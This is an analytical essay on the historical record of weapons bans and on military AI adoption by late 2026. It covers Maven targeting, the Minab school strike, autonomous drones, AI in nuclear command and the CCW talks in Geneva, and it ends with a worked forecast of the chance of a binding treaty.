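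The four doubtful successes are the neutron bomb, Japanese firearms, biological weapons and cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth credit the United States and the Soviet Union with tacitly refraining from neutron bombs, but the United States built about 700 neutron warheads and shells. Historians no longer believe that Japan gave up its guns. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention that bans such weapons, and Crootof calls the convention's success debatable. In 2015 she thought it too early to judge the ban on cluster munitions, and many of the main users remain outside it.

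Limits on Russian and American nuclear launchers also need recoding, because the last treaty that set them expired in February 2026. Together, the five changes lower the success rate across all 41 attempts from 61 to 49 per cent.

Bans that came after use did better in every row of the table, which is surprising, because a weapon not yet used has fewer defenders inside an army. One reason may be that negotiators can learn from an earlier attempt. The gas protocol of 1925 followed the failed declaration of 1899, and the mine treaty of 1997 followed weak rules from 1980. Governments also know more about a weapon's effects after a war. Scharre and Lamberth observe that people did not fully understand the horror of gas until armies used it.

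The evidence for a difference is still weak. Moving the submarine entries and also adding the five place bans makes the rates almost equal, at 9 of 14 and 11 of 17. Even with the original coding, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in nine if timing made no difference (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The test also assumes that the cases are independent, which they aren't, since gas appears three times and mines twice. The figures don't support the idea that early bans last better, and they only weakly support the idea that early bans last worse.

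### Missing cases and poor technologies

The 61 per cent rate covers only attempts that governments or scholars thought worth recording. A proposal that never reached a conference is unlikely to be on the list. Adding ten such failures would lower the rate to 25 of 51, or 49 per cent, while adding ten unrecorded successes would raise it to 35 of 51, or 69 per cent. The appendix also leaves out most decisions that states made on their own, such as Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons and the cancellation of Project Pluto.

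Maas's 160 cases also cannot show how often states pass up useful weapons, because nobody has counted every weapon that states seriously considered. If all 160 were genuine cases of restraint, the rate of restraint would be 16 per cent out of 1,000 comparable technologies considered, or 1.6 per cent out of 10,000. Nobody knows which total is closer to the truth, and many of his cases are not weapons.

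Maas warns that his survey may undercount restraint, since unbuilt weapons are easily forgotten. But it could also overcount restraint, because it relies on one person's judgement of what qualifies.

Many of the listed technologies may simply have been poor ones. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. But electric cars' short battery range alone could explain why buyers who wanted to tour chose other cars. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the short range was part of what gave electric cars their image.

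The scholars concede much of the objection in the case of weapons. Scharre and Lamberth write that most of the successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. The two exceptions that Crootof suggests, gas and mines, account for only three of the 15 successes in the table's first row. Scharre and Lamberth reply that if usefulness were all that mattered, far more states would use gas. Bret Devereaux answers that modern armies have better ways to do what gas does.

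Officers' opinions at the time help test the objection case by case. It holds for radiological weapons, which disappointed the people who tested them, but not for gas in the Pacific war, which senior American generals wanted to use, or for Finland's mines, which its army had planned to rely on. Other cases depend on what else was available. The nuclear ramjet's engine worked, but the United States dropped the missile, mainly because ballistic missiles could do its job and partly because of the cost and danger of flight tests.

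A study of restraint should leave out the poor technologies, because rejecting them isn't evidence that governments can resist a tempting weapon. But a forecast of how many promising weapons will reach the battlefield should include them, because officials often can't tell in advance which ones will disappoint.

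## Military AI by December 2026: what has been adopted and what is held back

Most of the weapons in the scholars' comparisons have had decades to succeed or fail, but armed forces have used modern AI in war for only a few years. They have adopted some uses much faster than others. The American military now relies on AI to find and rank targets. Drones in Ukraine often steer themselves through the last part of an attack, but few reports of weapons choosing human targets on their own are well established. No nuclear power has said that it would let AI decide whether to launch.

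### Choosing targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for vehicles, buildings and people. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built, now combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. It suggests targets and helps staff officers match them with weapons.

Commanders like Maven because it saves staff and time. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people could do roughly what had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, but even a much smaller saving would matter to an army.

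In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon now also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

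The war on Iran caused much of the growth in 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Harper's conference audience that American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures don't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because staff had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war.

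The speed has not won the war. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, reportedly told Washington that he had nearly run out of listed targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He was criticizing strategy rather than Maven's performance, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as their makers intended.

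Israel has used similar tools in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked each target independently.

### The school at Minab

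On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, and other counts range from 150 to 175. President Trump at first blamed Iran.

The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March into a strike on a school in Iran, but the results were still secret on 26 November. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

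The most detailed account is a September Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials involved in the unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline names only AI, but the findings list four causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

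The other company in the dispute is Anthropic, whose Claude model reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude was involved in the strike.

Without the review, outsiders can't tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target or officers took it from an old list. The difference matters because people also mistake civilians for military targets without AI, as the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such errors often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed them up. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, so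 companies don't supply them.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the school strike in Minab, Iran. The strike has not slowed the spread of the Maven system, which gained tens of thousands of users in the following months, while the Pentagon's inquiry was still open.

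### Drones that attack by themselves

Pilots steer most of the small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, and jamming often cuts the link just before the drone arrives. Engineers have therefore added a cheap computer that locks onto the target the pilot has picked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Both armies can also avoid jamming without this guidance by using drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable.

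A drone with this guidance is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the target. Some older weapons meet the definition, but they attack only narrow classes of object. Reports of autonomous attacks on soldiers and vehicles come mainly from UN investigators, a Ukrainian company and Ukrainian military intelligence.

| Weapon | What it does without further human action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
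| Phalanx, an American ship's gun | Shoots at incoming missiles in automatic mode | The US Navy describes it openly |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone | Circles until it detects a radar, then dives on it | The manufacturer advertises it |
| Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in Libya in 2020 | Could attack without a link to an operator | UN investigators reported it in 2021; the manufacturer says an operator must approve each attack |
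| Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, in 2023 | Found and attacked vehicles, on a small scale | The company told New Scientist |
| V2U, a Russian drone, in 2025 | Searches for and selects targets | Ukrainian military intelligence reported it |

The last three rows are unconfirmed claims. The UN investigators did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in its autonomous mode. Saker's developers had a product to promote, and Ukrainian intelligence has reason to stress how dangerous Russian weapons are. Battlefield evidence seldom shows whether a drone attacked autonomously, because the same drone can often attack with or without an operator's approval and the wreck looks the same either way.

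In November 2026, campaigners for a ban said that drones able to choose and strike targets had appeared in some conflicts but that armies had not introduced them widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). This is fairly strong evidence that widespread use had not begun, because campaigners have reason to emphasise the danger.

### Nuclear command

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had joined the United States in saying so. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia has not made one.

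The statement is short and not legally binding, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it. It covers only the decision to use the weapons. It doesn't mention AI that looks for incoming missiles, plans strikes or advises a president, although a faulty warning could lead a human to make a disastrous choice. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve these tasks but must never make the decision.

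The United States has not always pressed for wider agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. It included a passage on the subject in its February 2023 draft declaration on military AI, then removed the passage before other countries endorsed the final text that November.

In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider a system able to retaliate by itself. The usual objection is that warning systems make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

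David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system to launch missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. They rejected it and built Perimeter, which left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker. They gave up little military advantage, because the officers could still order retaliation within minutes. Leaders also have a selfish reason not to give a machine the launch decision, which is among their greatest powers. The 2024 statement therefore probably confirmed what both governments already wanted.

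### Where uptake is slow

Maven took nine years to become an ordinary purchase. In 2022 an official blamed Congress for delaying its move out of the original project (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a "program of record", with a regular place in the budget, by the end of September.

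Buying drones has been harder. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme, which was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the programme had delivered hundreds. Some models were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to make in large numbers.

Mazol told Harper's audience that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that secure ones are very expensive. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund its own secure data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal. Stanley said that the military was good at using AI for tactical tasks but had not connected its supply data well enough to prepare for a war lasting months. The military connected its targeting data sooner, probably because the Maven project had worked on it since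 2017.

Britain has similar difficulties. In *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (January 2025), the House of Commons Defence Committee found a gap between the defence ministry's ambitions and its practice. The committee called for better digital systems, better data management and more people with AI skills.

Training also has to prevent people from trusting AI too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a short course could make officers worse at judging a machine's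 advice.

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues, warns that a system may fail when a war differs from its training data. It recommends that commanders decide in advance which questions staff may put to the system. Trust is also an issue for the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its fighters. Frank Kendall, a former air force secretary, said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises would be the key to trust, according to Defense News.

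Officials who describe these delays want more AI, so the delays are more like the trouble armies had adopting tanks than the decision to ban blinding lasers. They also fit Horowitz's idea of adoption capacity. A Maven account costs far less than an aircraft carrier, but using it well requires new habits, new training and data that many offices have kept to themselves.

### American policy and company limits

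The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves them to decide what is appropriate in each case. It does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people think it does.

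The directive mainly requires a review in which senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Weapons that defend a ship or base under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The Pentagon made this rule for itself and can change it without asking Congress. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy, and in October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

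Technology companies have set their own limits and sometimes withdrawn them. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Its Gemini model is now on the Pentagon's internal AI portal, where Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

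Anthropic lost its place as a military supplier after it kept its limits on how the military could use Claude. It had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth used two laws to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

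The company gave different reasons for its two limits. It said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that could lapse as models improve. It opposes domestic surveillance on principle, as a violation of fundamental rights.

The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of them, finding "unlawful retaliation" and no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might cause an operation to fail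 by shutting down partway through.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

The Pentagon had other suppliers throughout the dispute. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government said, in a lawsuit over a data centre, that it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran. When a company refuses to supply AI for some use, the state gives up that use only if every other capable supplier also refuses or the state itself decides against it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. So the quarrel with Anthropic was partly about whether the company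 or the government should have the final say.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025, 42 countries said the text was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

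Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then tried to turn the discussions into treaty negotiations. In October 2026 they proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of talks a year for the next two years and a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans and notes that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject.

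The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Delegates got round this by talking informally. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any talks must take account of states' defence interests.

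The United States opposed a treaty and proposed five more years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and voluntary parts, and Germany avoided the word "binding". Several of the states resisting a treaty have advanced drone industries, and none of the seven states that proposed negotiations is a leading military power.

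In the final hours, the states that wanted a treaty softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the conference agreed that the experts would spend 2027 and 2028 working to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, but gave them no mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Jurist, a legal news service, countries will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

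Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this result a significant step forward, since the experts now have an instrument to write. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

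Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of support during the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as countries that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Support from all 98 would not have changed the outcome, because the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus.

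## Forecasting military AI from this record

The Geneva compromise of November 2026 left governments free to accept or refuse binding rules on autonomous weapons. Past cases can help estimate what governments will do, but only for one use of AI at a time. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity, and a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could have kept that pledge, but governments restricted particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets and poison gas.

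### Five uses of AI

The table judges five military uses by the tests that Horowitz applies to adoption and Scharre and Lamberth apply to restraint.

| Test | Staff work and intelligence | Targeting support | Autonomous weapons against vehicles | Autonomous weapons against people | AI in nuclear launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness compared with substitutes | High: the alternative is more staff | High: armies want more targets, faster | High where jamming cuts radio links, though fibre-optic drones are a partial substitute | High against soldiers on foot, though piloted drones, mines and artillery also stop them | Low for retaliation, which officers can order; higher for making threats |
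| Cost and organisational change | Cheap software, slow changes in data and habits | The same, plus training in when to distrust it | Cheap parts, but hard to make reliably in large numbers | The same, plus much harder testing | Small cost, but leaders would give up power |
| Fear of a reply in kind | None | Weak | Weak: the enemy will probably use them anyway | Some: the enemy can copy them quickly | Strong: a false alarm could start a nuclear war |
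| Clarity of a possible line | None | Poor: checking a target is a matter of degree | Fair: vehicles only, but people ride in them | Fair: no machine chooses a person | Good: a human decides |
| Can others verify it? | No | No | Hardly: the difference lies in software | Hardly: the difference lies in software | No |
| States needed | Nearly all | Dozens | Dozens, and armed groups | Dozens, and armed groups | Nine |
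| Most likely by 2030 | General adoption | General adoption by rich armies, with varying rules on human checks | Wide use | Some use, with national limits but no general ban | Humans keep the decision, with more AI in warning and planning |

Nobody is trying to ban AI in staff work, so only money, data and habits will slow it. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. AI targeting support is almost as hard to limit, because a government that promises a human will check every target could still spend either 20 seconds or an hour on each check.

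Weapons that attack by themselves are easier to define, at least on paper. FIIA's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a Finnish briefing paper, describes three levels of control. A human "in the loop" must approve each use of lethal force, a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" cannot intervene once the weapon is active. The same drone can often operate at more than one level. The states developing these weapons argue that they save soldiers' lives, free up manpower and keep working when jamming cuts communications. Those advantages apply to attacks on both vehicles and people.

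A limit on machines attacking people has better prospects than one on machines attacking vehicles, because a machine can recognise a tank more easily than it can tell whether a person is fighting, wounded or surrendering. But an army that lets machines attack trucks will also kill people in and around them. Lamberth and Scharre warn in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that rules are hard to keep when states can break them by accident. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides soon gave up trying to spare cities.

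A limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions would be the clearest to draw and would involve the fewest states. But *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have disavowed automated launch without formally renouncing it. Relations between the nuclear powers have also worsened. The last Russian-American treaty on launchers has lapsed, and in May 2026 a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

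A state might also want automated launch because it could make nuclear threats more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and members of the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe because the leader who carried it out would face retaliation, but automation removes that leader's chance to reconsider.

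The experiment measured reactions to an imaginary crisis in one country, so it does not show that any government would accept the risk of a machine's mistake. A state would also have to convince its enemy that nobody could switch the system off. But the result means that restraint on automated launch cannot rest on the idea that such a system would be useless.

AI will probably come closer to the decision to launch nuclear weapons without making it. Scharre and Depp report work on using AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that the United States is modernising those systems and that AI could improve how they process, check and present warnings of an attack.

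### Capability, adoption and proof

Forecasters often confuse what AI will be able to do with what armed forces will do with it. *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability* surveyed 30 experts on how twelve technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China until 2040. A similar forecast would have been little help in predicting whether armies would adopt tanks or use them well. Engineers could design a tracked armoured vehicle by 1911, but armies saw no use for one at the time. France had good tanks in 1940 but used them poorly because of its doctrine.

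A state can also adopt a technology without outsiders learning of it. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked forecasters with strong records on the prediction site Metaculus whether the United States or China would make a neural network, the technology behind modern AI, an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028. Public evidence had to emerge by 2038 for the adoption to count. The forecasts were 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

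The lower figure for China does not mean that the forecasters expected more restraint there. One of them gave the following estimates:

| | Chance of adoption | Chance that the public finds out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| China | 70% | 15% | about 11% |

This forecaster thought China more likely to adopt the technology and much less likely to reveal it.

Forecasts about autonomous weapons have the same weakness. In 2025, Metaculus asked when a G20 country would first field lethal AI weapons that need no human approval. The median forecast from 17 people was May 2031, with the middle half of the forecast between April 2029 and July 2037. Russia belongs to the G20, so if Ukrainian intelligence is right about Russia's V2U drone, this may already have happened, and the forecast is partly a guess about when somebody will prove it.

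### A worked forecast

Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2030, the United States, Russia and China will all accept a binding treaty against autonomous weapons that attack people. Accepting means signing the treaty or joining the consensus that adopts it. It does not require ratification, which could take much longer. The United States, for example, did not join the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers until 2009. The numbers below are illustrative, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

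Scharre and Lamberth list 11 arms control attempts that began before the weapon had seen much use, and four of them (36 per cent) succeeded. Those four covered exploding bullets, undetectable fragments, neutron bombs and blinding lasers. The other seven covered gas, aircraft, submarines, anti-satellite weapons and intermediate-range missiles, all of which armed forces came to value. None of these attempts clearly succeeded, though two worked partly or for a time.

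Autonomous weapons look more like the seven than the four. With so few cases, no successes does not prove that success is impossible. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(0 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2) ≈ 11 per cent

Counting the two partial cases as successes gives 3 out of 9, or 33 per cent. A middle value of 20 per cent is reasonable, but it may be too low, because the sorting of cases relies on hindsight (nobody in 1899 knew how useful aircraft would become) and because a signature is easier to get than lasting restraint.

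The next step is to estimate the chance that all three powers would accept a binding text if governments agreed on any real limit at all. The record of the Geneva conference is discouraging. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the conference had dropped them. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. One chance in four seems generous, but governments change, and all three countries accepted the ban on blinding lasers.

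The experts will be drafting until the end of 2028, which leaves two years before the deadline to make the text binding and win over three governments. The mine treaty took fourteen months from invitation to signature, but it went ahead without these three. The one-in-three estimate allows for a quick agreement after a change of policy.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past bans begun before much use | 36% | 36% | 36% |
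| Only weapons that armed forces came to value | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| All three powers accept a binding text | × 1/10 = 1.1% | × 1/4 = 5% | × 1/2 = 17% |
| They do so by the end of 2030 | × 1/5 = 0.2% | × 1/3 = 1.7% | × 1/2 = 8% |

The central estimate is about 2 per cent, within a range from well under 1 per cent to about 8. The calculation probably counts the weapons' usefulness twice, since it is part of the reason the powers oppose a treaty. Without the adjustment for usefulness, the estimate is 36% × 1/4 × 1/3, or 3 per cent. The ends of the range are extreme, since reaching either one would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

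Other forecasters have reached similar figures. The forecast on a 2021 Metaculus question about whether the United States will sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons by the end of 2030 stood at 5 per cent in autumn 2025, before the Geneva conference. The user crule's earlier copy of the question shows 11 per cent. Both figures cover only the United States, so they are consistent with a lower figure for three countries. Metaculus users give higher odds to AI treaties in general. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, shows 19 per cent for 2030 and 30 per cent for 2035.

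A treaty without the three powers is much more likely, and a fair guess is one chance in four by the end of 2030. Løvold concludes that governments serious about limits will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as opponents of mines did in 1996. The 98 countries open to a binding agreement could start without the others, but the drafting in Geneva gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. Such a treaty would bind mainly countries that do not expect to need the weapons, and recent withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest that some might leave if they came to feel threatened.

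### Is adoption close to inevitable?

People who expect states to adopt military AI can point to the one finding all the scholars agree on, that states rarely give up weapons that work. Lena Trabucco writes in a Hoover Institution article that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. AI is useful for almost everything an army does, and an army that refuses it cannot count on its enemies to do the same. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that the speed of adoption may decide the next war because the technology is mostly commercial and widely available, and officials who believe this will hurry to adopt it.

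AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case for this. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and more capable systems might learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use. The spread of Maven fits this view, and the strike at Minab did not slow it.

The argument is strong for AI as a whole and weaker for any single use. Chemistry was also useful, civilian and impossible to ban, and most states still gave up poison gas. The United States built many nuclear reactors but abandoned its plan to power aircraft with one. A general technology gives states many ways to do the same job, which can make a particular weapon easier to forgo.

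### Will armies adopt AI slowly and badly?

Perry World House argues that the speed at which armed forces absorb AI matters more than the speed at which AI improves, because their advantage comes from training, doctrine and routine. The history of tanks supports this view. Most armies had tanks for more than twenty years before they learned how to use them, and the Soviet Union forgot what it had learned. The American military has had trouble of the kind this view predicts, with unconnected supply data and deliveries of hundreds of drones instead of thousands. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in its case for slow diffusion, adds legal liability, official approval and a lack of infrastructure, none of which a better model removes by itself.

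But war shortens these delays. Britain sent tanks into battle nineteen months after Churchill set up his committee, and the United States created an armoured force within weeks of the fall of France. Ukraine has repeatedly changed its drones during the war. A forecast of slow adoption therefore depends on peace, and it applies to each army separately, since French delays did not slow Germany down.

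Slow adoption also does not amount to restraint. An army may buy a system quickly but learn its weaknesses slowly, which is more dangerous for civilians than either refusing the system or using it well. If over-reliance on AI did contribute to the strike at Minab, the strike is an example of this.

### Can states agree on narrow limits?

People who think military AI can be restricted take the ban on blinding lasers as their model, because it forbids one purpose for lasers but not lasers themselves. Scharre and Lamberth think early rules last longer when they concern what a weapon is for, because its technical details will change. A rule against weapons designed to select and kill people would follow this pattern, as would a promise that a human will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

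Lamberth and Scharre list other early limits that have held, including those on nuclear weapons in orbit, on the seabed and on the moon, and on changing the weather or environment as a weapon. But no state had a strong interest in putting missiles on the moon. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil studies agreements since 1850 that were made before the technology they covered, and argues that they appeal only to states that expect to lose their lead soon. The American position on blinding lasers fits this argument, because a Chinese company was already selling one. Governments that lead in autonomous weapons have not yet shown that they expect to lose their lead.

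The other difficulty is that states have trouble observing a limit alone. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. "Unilateral restraint is rare," Morrow concluded. A government that cannot see whether its enemy is keeping a promise about software will be tempted to assume it is not. This difficulty is serious for autonomous weapons and less so for nuclear launch, where each government has its own reasons to keep a human in charge whatever the others do.

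### How far the past cases apply

Military AI differs from most weapons in the historical record in three ways that matter to a forecast. Civilian companies develop it, it improves from month to month, and armies can add it to existing weapons through software.

Military AI's civilian origin is its least unusual feature. The first tanks used tractor technology, and chlorine was an industrial chemical before Germany released it at Ypres. In those cases the army had to build a separate weapon, whereas an office worker and a targeting officer can now use versions of the same model. This makes it nearly impossible to keep the technology from armed forces, but it also gives companies a say in its use, as the quarrel over Claude showed. Perry World House notes that commercial developers already publish some of their standards and testing practices, so governments can refer to these in an agreement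 without revealing secret programmes.

Because AI is improving quickly, judgements about its military use go out of date sooner than those about earlier technologies. The United States' reasons for cancelling its nuclear ramjet in 1964 held for decades, but a general who rejects an autonomous drone today because it confuses farmers with soldiers may have to reconsider next year. Restraint based on unreliability, like Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, is therefore weaker than it would have been in the past. Perry World House argues, however, that armed forces change so slowly that an agreement made now would govern abilities still taking shape years later. That argument is more convincing for AI used by large staffs than for small drones, which a workshop near the front can modify.

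Software makes the biggest difference. Finland needed several years to destroy a million mines and will need factories to replace them, so other states could watch its policy change. A state that had promised to keep a human in control of its drones could reverse that with an update. Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways to check such a promise:

- Inspectors could examine the software itself, but the state could change it after they left. Continuous monitoring, or limits built into the hardware, might solve this in future.
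- A treaty could limit features that outsiders can see. To prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people, for instance, it could ban all small armed drones. Armies in Ukraine depend on those drones, so this has little chance today.
- States could agree on behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships must act near other ships. Rivals can observe that at sea, but not inside a nuclear command centre.
- States could restrict advanced chips. That might slow the largest AI models, but the guidance computer on an attack drone is cheap and ordinary.

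None of these would currently let the United States, Russia and China trust one another's drones, so the success rate of past bans is probably too high a starting estimate for a ban on autonomous weapons, even after adjusting for military usefulness.

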